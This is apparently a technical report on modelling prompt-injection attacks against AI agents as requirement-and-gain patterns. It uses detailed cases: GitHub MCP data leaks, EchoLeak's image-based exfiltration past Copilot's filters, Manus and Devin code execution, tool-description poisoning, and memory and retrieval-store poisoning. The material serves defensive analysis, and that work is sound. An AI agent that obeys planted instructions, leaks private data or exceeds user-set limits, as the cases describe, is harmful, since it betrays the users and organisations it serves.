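Each pattern has a requirement, R, and a set of gains, G. R consists of capabilities joined by AND and OR. G lists what the attacker has once the attack succeeds. Both use the same vocabulary, so one pattern's gain can satisfy part of another's requirement.

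To find the patterns that apply to an agent:

1. Start with the capabilities in its configuration.
2. Add the implied capabilities, which nobody listed but which follow from those already in the set.
3. Add the gains of every pattern whose R now holds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

A pattern applies if its R holds in the final set. In symbols, if S is the set at the start of a round, the next set is

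S′ = S ∪ I(S) ∪ G(S)

where I(S) contains the capabilities implied by S, and G(S) contains the gains of all patterns whose R holds in S. The process stops when S′ = S. This is essentially the forward search of Ammann and colleagues, with implied capabilities added.

The search always ends, because the vocabulary is finite and nothing leaves the set. The order in which the analyst checks the patterns does not affect the final set. Patterns also cannot support each other in a circle. If one pattern needs a stolen password to obtain a file, and another needs that file to obtain the password, neither applies unless the attacker can get the file or the password in some other way.

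R must not contain NOT. With NOT, a capability added in a later round could make a requirement false after the search had counted the capabilities gained from that attack, and the result would depend on the order in which the search applied the patterns. An analyst who wants to write "does not ask for confirmation" should instead write a positive ability, such as "can publish without anyone's review". Ammann and colleagues ban NOT for the same reason. They also avoid OR, by splitting an exploit with alternatives into several exploits. Splitting gives the same result as allowing OR, but agents have so many outbound channels that it would fill a catalogue with nearly identical patterns.

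### The GitHub exploit, step by step

Invariant Labs demonstrated its attack on a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone could file an issue (a bug report or request) on the public repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for an agent. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, which was connected to the account through the GitHub MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched private data and put it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked data included the names of private repositories and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

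The harm is that an outsider has the contents of a private repository. Working backwards from there gives these steps:

| Step, last to first | What must hold | Kind of condition | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider reads the pull request | The public can open the repository it is in | Attacker's reach | A copy of the private data |
| The agent publishes the pull request | Its credential allows pull requests there | Agent's capability | Private data in a public place |
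| The agent fetches private data | Its credential also reads private repositories | Agent's capability | Private data in the model's context |
| The model follows the planted text | The text persuades the model | Model's obedience | Influence over the agent's requests |
| The agent opens the issue | It has a tool that reads issues | Agent's capability | Text in front of the model |
| The owner asks about open issues | The owner makes an ordinary request | User's action | An agent on its way to the text |
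| An outsider files the issue | Anyone may file one | Attacker's reach | Text waiting for an agent |

A first draft of R would contain three capabilities: reading public issues, reading private repositories and creating public pull requests. Each needs some correction before it passes the deletion test.

Without the tool for reading issues, the agent never receives instructions that an attacker puts in an issue. But if it reviews pull requests from strangers, the attacker can put the same instructions there. The analyst should therefore replace "reads public issues" with "reads text that outsiders can write". Removing that broader capability stops the attack, because strangers' instructions can then no longer reach the model.

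Removing access to private repositories also stops the attack, because an agent whose credential covers only the Pacman game's repository has no private code to leak. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs. The draft precondition is still slightly wrong if it specifies a single credential for public and private repositories. An agent with two credentials could leak the same data, as long as it can reach the stranger's text and the private repository in one session.

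The session matters because another remedy that Invariant Labs proposes limits the agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has read an issue in the public repository, it can't open a private one. The agent therefore loses an ability during the session, which violates the monotonicity assumption. If the configuration lists reading public issues and reading private repositories as separate abilities, the search will report that the attack applies even though the rule prevents it. Writing the condition as "can read outsiders' text and private repositories in the same session" avoids this false alarm.

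A fuller notation could record such losses. *Safety Graph* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial and other physical systems, gives each attack one set of facts that it makes true and another that it makes false. Recording losses makes the order of steps matter again and the search harder. Ignoring them is better for a first screening because, if R contains no NOT, this can produce false alarms but not missed attacks. An analyst can check the alarms by hand.

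The rule may not stop an attack in which the planted text arrives on a web page. The agent may then open a private repository as its first and only one, which the rule allows, and could send the data out by email. This route fits a broader pattern than the one Invariant Labs demonstrated, and an operator who relies on the rule should check for it.

As written, the precondition that the agent can create pull requests fails the deletion test, because the agent could send the data another way. It could post a comment on a public issue, if its credential allows that, or make a web request to the attacker's server. The attack needs a channel that the attacker can read, and the analyst can list the known examples joined by OR.

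R never included the owner's request, so deleting the request doesn't change R, but it does show how much this condition varies between deployments. An agent that sorts new issues every night would open the planted one without any request. CVSS has three values for user interaction, and this attack could receive any of them. The nightly agent needs no interaction. Asking about open issues probably counts as "Passive", because the harm follows from ordinary use. Claude Desktop by default asks the user to confirm individual tool calls, and accepting these prompts counts as "Active". A record should describe the user's part in words and leave the score to someone who knows the deployment.

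After these corrections the record reads:

```
R = reads text that outsiders can write
    AND reads private repositories in the same session
    AND (creates public pull requests
         OR comments on public issues
         OR has another channel the attacker can read)

G = the attacker has private repository contents
```

Widening "private repositories" to "private data" would make R almost the same as Willison's lethal trifecta. The narrower record is still worth keeping because the operator can use it to see which permissions to inspect. CAPEC accommodates both by labelling patterns Meta, Standard or Detailed, from most abstract to most specific. A team could file the trifecta as a Meta pattern and the GitHub record beneath it.

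G needs the same restraint as R. Private repositories sometimes contain access keys, but adding "the attacker has a credential" to G would make every match trigger all the patterns that begin with a stolen credential, even for repositories with no keys. It is better to write a second pattern that requires the attacker to have the private repository contents AND the repository to contain a stored key, with the credential as its gain. The search then adds the contents in one round and adds the credential in the next only if the agent's configuration records a stored key.

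### Three common faults

| Faulty condition | Corrected condition |
|---|---|
| "Uses the GitHub MCP server" | "Reads outsiders' text and private repositories in one session, and has a channel the attacker can read" |
| "Can send email" | "Has a channel the attacker can read" |
| "The user has stopped checking tool calls" | Nothing in R; a note that approvals may lower the success rate |

A precondition based on a product name produces both false positives and false negatives. It flags an agent that uses GitHub's server with access to one public repository and no private ones, and it misses an agent that works with the same repositories through a command line. Invariant Labs mentions a similar attack that another company reported against GitLab Duo, an assistant on a rival platform. A search for GitHub's name would miss that attack. The record should include the product name and version number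 when the attack exploits a bug in particular versions of that product.

The precondition "can send email" describes only one way data can leave an agent. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections, includes a case that needs no sending tool. An attacker hid an instruction in a spreadsheet, which was then inspected by a command-line program that used a language model. The model only printed a certain sequence of characters, but the macOS Terminal interpreted them and looked up an internet address that contained the stolen data. A reviewer who checked that program's tools for email would have missed the risk. The precondition can also raise a false alarm, for example about an agent that can email only one internal archive that no outsider can read.

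The third fault is to treat a condition that helped the attacker as one the attack needed. Invariant Labs observes that many users let their agents run tools without confirming each call, which makes a leak easier. But people also approve calls they should refuse, as most of the developers in Anthropic's permission-prompt test did. An analyst who listed unchecked calls as a requirement would conclude that the attack can't work on any agent with a confirmation button, even one whose users click it without reading.

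Details of the planted text cause the same trouble when they are treated as preconditions. Many injections hide their instructions from human readers, but an injection can work without concealment. The GitHub issue, which *The Devil is in the Context* classes as visible, was written to look like an ordinary problem for the agent to investigate. An operator who treated concealment as a precondition would clear an agent that reads only plain text, even though the GitHub issue would have worked on that agent too. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, includes concealment among the seven components in his model of an injection, but he advises labelling attacks by the tools they target, where data or commands end up, and the attacks' effects, because a model can turn many different wordings into the same action. Concealment is still worth recording for people who build filters.

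## What attacks through tools and outbound channels require

In the GitHub exploit, the agent leaked private data through a pull request it created with one of its own tools. The program that displays an agent's answers can also send data, so a record for data theft has to cover more than tools. Unwanted actions and command execution require neither an outbound channel nor private data, so an agent that passes a check for theft may still be vulnerable to both. An attacker who controls a tool's description may not need to send the agent an email or plant text on a web page.

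### Data theft

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's data. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could use it to steal that data by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint sites. Only employees could use it, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot retrieved outside mail along with internal documents when both seemed relevant to a question.

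Copilot read outsiders' text and private data together, but it appeared to have no way of sending anything out. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) note that Copilot could not send email on its own. It could only write an answer on the employee's screen.

Copilot's answer was itself the outbound channel. Like the emails in the Copilot Cowork case, it could contain an image that the employee's program would request as soon as it displayed the text. The attacker's email made Copilot put private information into the image's web address, so the request sent that information out even if no image came back.

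Microsoft had restricted Copilot's page to loading images from approved domains, but the researchers found a Microsoft Teams service on one of those domains that would fetch outside addresses on request. The employee's program sent its request to that service, which then contacted the attacker. The email also had to get past a classifier that looked for injections, and the answer had to get past a filter that removed outside links. The automatic loading belongs in the precondition, unlike those two filters, because without it the attacker would have needed a click or some other channel.

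Aim's researchers built several versions of EchoLeak, and what the employee had to do depended on the channel. In the simplest version, Copilot's answer contained a link that the employee had to click. Another version loaded an image through SharePoint, which worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams version required neither a click nor an accepted invitation, which is why people call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack. The employee still had to ask Copilot something, and Copilot's search had to retrieve the malicious email. An attacker could make retrieval more likely by writing the email to be relevant to many common questions.

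Very little of this appears in the official record. The entry reproduced by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, as *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes a command injection in Copilot that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, but it doesn't mention the email or the image. The severity score adds little. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both assessed it as needing no privileges and no user interaction. An analyst needs the discoverers' account to write a precondition that could apply to other products.

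Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public, and said no customers had been affected. Ravia believes no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. It is less clear what the fix removed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images, and links of the kind the attack used, from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft "reportedly" introduced options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. They did not test either change. The stripping limits what an outsider's text can carry into the model, and the options, where a company uses them, keep that text away from private data. As described, neither change stops the employee's program from loading an image in an answer, so an analyst should not treat that channel as closed.

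Other products have leaked data in the same way. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, where Google Forms stores data sent in a web address. Images can also be embedded in other displayed content, as with a flaw in the code editor Cursor listed in Willison's *The Summer of Johann*. Cursor could draw diagrams containing images from any address.

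A list of approved domains therefore still lets data out if outsiders can collect data on even one of those domains, or make one of its services forward a request. The same applies to lists that limit an agent's own network access. The list suggested for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, included azure.net, and Willison points out that anyone can rent a server with an address under that domain.

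A company that monitors traffic on its own laptops may also miss data sent out by an agent that runs elsewhere. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an email made the agent search a Gmail inbox and open a web address containing what it found. The agent was browsing from its provider's servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request might therefore not appear in the user's browser or the employer's logs.

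Data can leave even through a tool that the agent is expected to use. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the agent had to prepare a product offer, and a memo claimed that the task required restricted personal details. The tool request had a field where those details would fit. The models disclosed protected details in 60 of the 120 sessions, which included some without a restriction. They copied 195 values in total, an average of just over three of the four available in each of those 60 sessions. To steal the data this way, an attacker would also have to be able to read what the tool receives.

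The general record for data theft widens the GitHub one:

```
R = reads text that outsiders can write
    AND reads private data in the same session
    AND (opens web addresses that the model has written
         OR sends messages that outsiders can read
         OR shows answers in a program that loads outside content
         OR passes data to a tool whose records the attacker can read)

G = the attacker has private data
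```

The alternative about showing answers describes the program that displays them to the user, so the same agent may meet R in a browser but not in an app that never loads images. The configuration should therefore list every program that displays the agent's output, including terminals, since the macOS Terminal leaked data by looking up an address in printed text.

Ravia's definition of "private data" also extends beyond files to the chat history and anything loaded into the conversation in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. An agent with no access to documents can still leak what its user has typed.

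### Unwanted actions

Microsoft (2025) lists unintended actions with the user's credentials alongside data theft as possible results of an injection. An attacker who wants a file deleted or a payment made does not need anything sent back. The record is shorter than the one for theft:

```
R = reads text that outsiders can write
    AND can change something that its user or others rely on

G = the attacker has caused that change
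```

An attack that makes an agent send harmful mail needs no private data, as with the agent that edits a public wiki. Suppose an agent reads public web pages and can send mail from an employee's address but cannot open the inbox. A malicious page could still make it send colleagues a false payment request. Closing the inbox to prevent theft does not stop this attack. Sending mail appears in the records for both attacks, as an outbound channel for theft and as the harmful act itself for the false request.

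An attack on the general-purpose agent Manus shows how to separate unwanted actions from data theft. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a tool that could open a port on the agent's machine to the internet without human approval. Injected text made Manus use this tool to expose the machine's code editor, then send the editor's address and password to the attacker. Opening the port was an unwanted action that required no private data, while sending the password was theft. Recording them separately lets an operator see that removing the port tool would leave the theft possible but make the stolen password much less useful, because outsiders could no longer reach the editor through that port.

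The Manus case also shows why G has to name the particular change. An entry such as "a code editor is open to strangers" can satisfy another pattern's requirement, but "has caused a change" is too vague to satisfy any. The change can look trivial. Willison lists the case of Amp, a coding agent that an attacker could trick into editing its own configuration and so into running arbitrary commands. A reviewer who recorded only "can edit files" would have missed that editing one of those files let an attacker run commands.

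As written, R will match most agents that have any tools, so it is best kept as a heading for narrower patterns such as sending messages, deleting records, spending money or changing who has access. An agent labelled "read-only" may still be able to change data. In the Superhuman attack, loading a web address was enough to add an entry to a form, so an agent that can open any address can write to any site that accepts data this way. If the agent browses while logged in to the user's accounts, opening a link might also confirm or cancel something.

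### Command execution

In 2026, the security company Salt Labs tested how Manus handled email from a connected Gmail account. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus recognised a simple malicious message, stopped before acting on it and told the user. Salt Labs then sent a disguised version. Manus ran its contents as code on a server, apparently while trying to decipher the message, and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

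The attack required both the Gmail connection, which let the stranger's email reach Manus, and the ability to run code. Without a code interpreter, Manus could have read the message, and perhaps been misled by it, but could not have run any code. A reviewer looking at either feature alone might reasonably have approved it, since people use an email connector to get help with their mail, and a code interpreter helps an agent calculate or convert files.

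A user who connects a Gmail account to an agent has to grant access to it, but may not know that the agent can already run code. Connections like this are common. TechRadar cites a 2026 Menlo report in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 33% to their web browsers. Users should therefore check whether an agent has a code interpreter when they add a new source of outside text, even if nothing else about the agent has changed.

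Email is not the only way in. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes an attack on Devin, a coding agent, in which instructions on a web page or in a GitHub issue made it download malware and run it. The attacker then had control of Devin's machine and could use any secrets stored there. Devin had to be able to download a program. Manus did not, because the code was in the email. Downloading therefore stays out of the general record:

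```
R = reads text that outsiders can write
    AND runs code or commands

G = the attacker's code runs in the agent's environment
```

G's value to an attacker depends on that environment. Salt Labs ran one basic statement and saw the expected result, which proves that outside text could become running code. TechRadar's account does not report that the code reached the user's files, other customers' data or the wider network. An interpreter in a sealed container with no credentials and no network access gives an attacker little beyond wrong results and wasted computing time. On a developer's laptop, G could give an attacker access to almost everything the developer can reach. The analyst should record what the environment contains as separate capabilities, so that the search can add the consequences where they apply.

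One of the two Manus attacks required a tool for opening ports, and the other required an interpreter. Removing either tool would have left the other attack possible.

### Manipulation through tool descriptions

An agent's model chooses tools by reading their descriptions. Each description is ordinary text written by the tool's supplier, and the software gives it to the model at the start of the task. If an attacker writes the description, the model reads the attacker's text before the agent opens any web page or email. Researchers call this tool poisoning.

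*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui et al., NDSS 2026) studies tools that attach themselves to other tools. One target was a YouTube search tool that expects its input in an unusual format. The researchers wrote a second tool and described it as a helper for preparing that input. The agent called the helper before searching, as the description suggested. The helper prepared the input, but it could also replace the search terms, so that a search for a political candidate returned videos about a scandal. The paper calls this polluting. The helper could also send the user's query to the attacker's server, which the paper calls harvesting.

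The researchers built a scanner called Chord to measure how common the problem was. For each tool, it writes malicious companion tools, gives an agent a suitable task and checks whether the attack works from start to finish. They ran it on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents. At least 75% could be hijacked, meaning the agent called the malicious tool as part of a task involving the genuine one. Harvesting worked against 72% of the hijacked tools and polluting against 68%, or roughly half of all 66 in each case.

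Those figures assume that the malicious tool is already among the agent's tools. Li and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers often import tools in bundles, volunteers write many of them, and some platforms publish tools without checking them. This is good evidence that a malicious tool could get in, but not of how likely that is. The 75% measures how exposed an agent would be after installing one. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of the tools have a bug, since the YouTube search tool worked as designed throughout.

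In harvesting, a malicious tool's description brings the attacker's text into the agent, and the inputs that the agent passes to the tool can carry data out. Li and colleagues obtained names, home addresses and records of medical searches this way in their experiments. An agent that handles private data but otherwise reads no outside content and has no way to send anything out can meet all the preconditions for data theft after installing one such tool.

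Zhou, Li and colleagues (October 2026), in *SEAL*, tested whether a poisoned tool keeps influencing an agent during a long task, since most earlier tests covered only one round of the agent loop. They gave agents a 20-round task with a harmless search tool and a malicious tool posing as a translator. The translator's description included an instruction to call it whenever a certain corrupted string appeared. The string appeared in only one round of each run, and the researchers ran the task 20 times for each round from the second onwards. For most models, the attack almost stopped working as the task went on. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, ignored the string from the start.

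The researchers suspected that the models stopped mentioning the string in their reasoning as the text grew longer, and so never acted on it. They tested this by writing the opening of the reasoning themselves and referring in it to the corrupted text. Qwen then called the malicious tool about 90% of the time even in its worst round. Similarly styled openings that did not mention the corruption had no consistent effect. SEAL automatically searches for a string that makes the model write such an opening itself. The attacker prepares the string on copies of publicly available tools, without knowing the victim's exact request or model.

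The main tests used seven tasks, such as recommending films and planning routes, with 52 points where the trigger could appear. Summed across tasks, the published results show the simple version of the attack succeeding at 4 points against Qwen and SEAL at 39. Against Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the simple version succeeded at 38 and SEAL at 47. How much SEAL adds therefore depends heavily on the model. Zhou and colleagues also report that the strings worked against much stronger models, including GPT-5.5.

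SEAL assumes that the victim has connected the attacker's tool. In the version behind those results, the attacker must also plant the corrupted string in content that another tool will fetch, such as a Wikipedia page. An agent that reads no outside content would be safe from this version. Another version puts the whole trigger in the tool's description, and the agent calls the tool when results from its other tools contradict each other. The attacker does not have to write those results, although the researchers supplied the contradictions in their tests. Attack success for this version was 41 points against Qwen and 40 against Llama.

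Each agent in the main tests had only two or three tools, fewer than many real agents have. On one task with six trigger points, a string prepared for three tools worked at four points when the agent had five tools, at two when it had eight, and at none when it had 20. A new string prepared for the 20-tool agent worked at four points. An attacker therefore needs a fair idea of which other tools the victim has installed. None of this belongs in R, because the agent is just as able to call the tool when it has many others.

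Success in these tests meant only that the agent called the malicious tool. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues had the tool either delete a local file or return a false security alert that ended the task. Most of the calls caused the intended harm. A malicious tool contains its own code, so an agent without an interpreter can still cause a file to be deleted if the tool runs where the file is stored.

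"Has installed a malicious tool" would nevertheless be too narrow a precondition. The researchers also gave an agent two tools that did the same job and rewrote the description of one. On two tasks, the agent chose that tool at 83% to 100% of the trigger points. They mention earlier work, MCP-ITP, in which a poisoned description made the agent misuse other tools without ever calling the poisoned one. What matters is who controls the text:

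```
R = loads a tool description that outsiders can write or change

G = reads text that outsiders can write
```

This G enables harm but is not itself a harm, so it repeats the opening condition of the other three records. An agent that can run commands but reads no mail or web pages does not match the command-execution pattern at first. Once it loads a description that an outsider controls, the search adds the missing condition and the pattern matches.

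If the outsider also runs the tool, a companion record covers harvesting:

```
R = uses a tool that an outsider runs

G = reads text that outsiders can write
    AND passes data to a tool whose records the attacker can read
```

"Outsider" needs a definition here, because most companies use tools that somebody else runs. The operator has to decide which suppliers to trust and write the decision down. Reviewing tool descriptions is a poor substitute for that decision. A checker built on GPT-4o found nothing wrong with any of the SEAL descriptions, and Li and colleagues point out that a tool can load its description from the attacker's server while it is in use, so the description may change after a reviewer approves it.

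### The four patterns compared

All the cases below are demonstrations by researchers, not attacks by criminals. The user's role in the Manus email case is inferred, because TechRadar does not describe it explicitly.

| Pattern | Entry point | Required tools | Outbound channel | User action | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Any outside text; in this case, an email | Access to private data | Required; in this case, an image that loaded automatically | Asking a question that brings up the email | EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
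| Unwanted actions | Any outside text | A tool that can make the change; in this case, one that opens ports | None | Giving the agent a task that involves the planted text | Manus exposing its code editor |
| Command execution | Any outside text; in this case, an email through the Gmail connector | A code interpreter or command line | None needed to run the code | Probably asking the agent to deal with the email | Salt Labs' test of Manus |
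| Manipulation through tool descriptions | The description of a connected tool | The poisoned tool, plus whatever the final harm requires | None needed to steer the agent; for harvesting, the malicious tool itself | Connecting the tool, then giving the agent an ordinary task | The false helper for LangChain's YouTube search |

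## What attacks through memory and retrieval stores require

In EchoLeak and the two Manus attacks, the harm came in the session in which the agent read the attacker's text. Persistent memory allows the harm to come in a later session. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and nothing else happens at that point. When the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

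For this attack to work, the agent must save the false address, find that entry again when the user makes the request, and then use it. Having memory is not enough, because a stranger's email cannot change a memory that holds only preferences the user typed into a settings page.

### Write, retrieve, act

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, state the three conditions formally:

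1. **Write:** while the agent processes the attacker's document, the system stores the memory the attacker wants.
2. **Retrieve:** a request in a later session brings that memory into the model's context.
3. **Act:** the model relies on the memory and does what the attacker intended.

An attempt succeeds only if all three hold, so the overall success rate is a product:

P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve, if written) × P(act, if retrieved)

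Many published figures cover only one of these factors, and it is not always clear which. The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* gives 60–89% as the share of retrieved memories that led to the attacker's intended action, but the introduction gives the same range as the rate at which the agent retrieved the memories. The paper also reports rates for the whole chain. With separate software managing the memory, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour in 41.0–73.9% of conversational tests, depending on the model. It caused the intended action in up to 66% of tests where the later task was close to the attacker's goal.

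Whether an outsider can write to memory depends largely on how the agent is built. In some assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model decides what to save and calls a memory tool. The attacker then has to get the model to make that call, and results vary widely. Pulipaka and colleagues got false memories stored in up to 99.8% of tests on GPT-5.5, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 they succeeded in only 15 of the 200 cases that targeted actions. In other systems, a separate program such as Mem0 selects what to save from the conversation. Because it runs after the exchange, it could store a claim that the main model had ignored.

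For the requirement R, the analyst needs to know only whether outside text can get into memory unreviewed:

```
R = reads text that outsiders can write
    AND saves some of what it reads to memory without anyone's review
    AND reads that memory in later sessions

G = reads text that outsiders can write in those later sessions
```

This G covers the gap in Meta's Rule of Two, which applies to one session at a time. A session that opens private files but no outside content still meets the first condition for data theft if it loads a memory influenced by a stranger's email.

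An attack through memory still requires a tool that can cause the harm. Redirecting a message requires permission to send mail, and deleting a file requires permission to delete it. An analyst should therefore keep the record for memory attacks separate and let the search combine it with the records for theft, unwanted actions and command execution.

### Memory compared with retrieval stores

An attacker has to reach a retrieval store by a different route, because the agent usually only reads from it.

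| | Persistent memory | Retrieval store |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually fills it | The agent or its memory software, during ordinary work | People, or pipelines that import documents |
| What the attacker needs | Text in something the agent reads, such as an email | Write access to a source that feeds the store, such as a shared folder |
| How often it changes | With almost every session | When someone updates the collection |
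| Who is affected | Usually one user, unless several share the memory | Everyone whose questions bring up the document |

Much of the research on poisoned retrieval stores goes back to two attacks from 2024. One of them, PoisonedRAG, inserts false passages into a store so that a model gives the attacker's answer to a chosen question. Each passage has to rank high enough for the search to return it, and it has to lead the model to give that answer. According to *DisarmRAG* (2025), PoisonedRAG improves the ranking by including the expected question in the passage.

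AgentPoison inserts malicious entries directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base and ties them to a trigger, so that requests containing the trigger retrieve those entries. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the entries poisoned.

Later attacks needed very little text. *ADMIT* (2025) reports an average success rate of 86% against fact-checking systems when fewer than one passage in a million was malicious. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses a single document, written as an update to existing knowledge rather than as an instruction. The attacker does not have to query the victim's system or know which embedding model it uses to measure similarity between texts.

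Real systems often clean long documents and split them into pieces before storing them. *Confundo* (2026) found that existing attacks worked only when this processing did not take place, for example because the documents were short. It presents an attack designed to survive the processing. *RAG Safety* (2025) tested systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. False facts easily reached the retrieved results, but the models were more resistant to them when writing answers.

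None of this changes the basic requirement, because even ToxicRAG's attacker must get one document into the store:

```
R = searches a retrieval store that takes in text outsiders can write

G = reads text that outsiders can write
```

Outsiders' text can enter a store even when only employees can add documents, for example when an employee saves a supplier's PDF to the shared folder or a pipeline imports customer tickets. To determine whether R holds, the analyst has to trace each source back to whoever can write to it.

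Low attack success is also weak evidence that a defence has made the store reliable. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, asked systems the same questions with clean and poisoned stores, with and without defences. The defences blocked some attacks, but they also caused systems to give the attacker's answer in some cases where they had not given it without the defence. A defence's ranking depended partly on how the researchers counted success.

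### GhostWriter's three success rates

Torres and colleagues tested their email attack, GhostWriter, against five memory agents (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS), each with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent first processed a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, so its memory was not empty. In each of 16 scenarios, the researchers sent one malicious email or invitation and then made an ordinary request of the kind the attacker had planned for. They repeated each scenario five times.

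| Stage | Average | What the average covers | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | About 98% | All agents and models | 100% except for Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite content before saving it |
| Retrieved | About 94% | Only GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79–100% with those models; as low as 57% with Gemini and 65% with Llama |
| Acted on | About 60% | All agents and models | 28–63% for ExpeL, the least vulnerable agent |

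The product of the three averages, 55%, isn't a valid end-to-end rate. The retrieval average leaves out the two models on which retrieval was poorer, and it is unclear which trials the 60% is a share of. Torres and colleagues call it the activation rate "after retrieval", which suggests that it covers only trials in which the agent retrieved the entry, but they give no formula. If it covers all trials, it is already the end-to-end rate, and multiplying would count the earlier failures twice. On either reading, the average end-to-end rate is at most about 60%.

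In every one of these trials, the user made a suitable request. In practice, a false email address for a colleague has no effect until the user asks the agent to email that colleague. The record should list this request under the user's part in the attack.

GhostWriter also shows why storing and retrieving are separate conditions. When the test was repeated with a standard prompt injection, written without later requests in mind, the agents stored it about as often. But it influenced later sessions in at most 16.7% of trials, mainly because the agents seldom retrieved it.

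The third condition does not require the model to obey a command. Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two styles, one giving orders and the other stating false facts or making polite requests. When they asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injections, it detected 85% of the attacks in the first style and 6% of those in the second. DataFilter, a model trained for this purpose, detected neither style. A false address, for example, looks like information that an assistant is supposed to use. The second style was less effective than the first at making agents exceed limits set by the user, such as a rule against sending mail without review.

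### Genuine entries and the MINJA attack

MINJA (Memory Injection Attack) is a 2025 method that lets a user with no special privileges poison an agent's memory through ordinary queries. In one scenario, hospital staff share an agent that looks up patient records and reuses earlier exchanges as examples. The attacker sends queries with added text claiming that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The attacker shortens that text over several queries, until the stored examples make the substitution look routine. A colleague who later asks about the first patient may receive the second patient's data.

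Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, report that MINJA's original tests achieved over 95% success at injection and 70% at the attack itself. They suspected that those tests had made the attack too easy, and repeated it with 50 versions of the added text. In the baseline, the memory was empty, the attacker sent two malicious queries, and the agent retrieved up to three entries. The team then added six genuine entries to the memory, two of them about the targeted patient.

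| Genuine entries already in memory | Entries retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | Up to 3 | About 6% | 0% |
| Six | Up to 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | Up to 10 | 38% | 27% |

If the memory starts empty, the agent can retrieve only the malicious entries, so the retrieval condition holds automatically. The six genuine entries gave the agent other examples to retrieve. This agent measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The malicious entries contained a second patient number that was not in the colleague's question, so genuine entries about the right patient often matched better.

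Increasing the malicious queries from two to four had no significant effect, because the extra entries contained the same second number and ranked just as poorly. Retrieving more entries helped the attacker, since lower-ranked entries then reached the model. Limiting retrieval to three entries therefore lowers the success rate but doesn't remove a precondition.

With Llama, the attack failed at the next condition. Sunil and colleagues report that when the memory also held genuine entries and the agent retrieved at most three, nearly all injections still succeeded, but the attack never did. They believe the model followed the correct examples. Their injection figures are hard to compare between models because they describe injection for Llama as acceptance into memory, but attribute GPT-4o-mini's drop from 100% to about 26% to the agent not retrieving the malicious entries.

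The study is good evidence that testing on an empty memory overstates the risk, but much weaker evidence that a full memory is safe. It used a single pair of patients, two older models and a crude measure of similarity. The researchers expect the attack to be very difficult in a hospital system with millions of records, but they tested only six. Agents retrieved most of GhostWriter's messages even among a week of genuine mail, because the messages were written to resemble likely requests.

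### What InjecMEM assumes

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to poison an agent's memory with one interaction. The injected text has two parts. The first mentions many common subjects within a topic, such as symptoms and treatments for health, so that later questions on that topic retrieve the text. The second is a short string that an optimisation program has tuned to make the model produce a chosen output wherever the string appears in its context.

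The attack assumes the following about the agent:

- It logs interactions in something close to their original wording.
- It chooses which entries to retrieve according to the new query, usually by similarity.
- It stores the attacker's text where the victim's later queries will search, either because users share a memory or because a compromised tool returned the text during the victim's own session.

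Its assumptions about the attacker are partly modest and partly demanding:

- The attacker submits the malicious text once and cannot read or edit the store.
- The attacker does not know how the memory system searches or summarises.
- The attacker has full access to the model's weights, or to those of a close relative, while preparing the string.
- The attacker knows the format in which the agent combines memories with the user's question.

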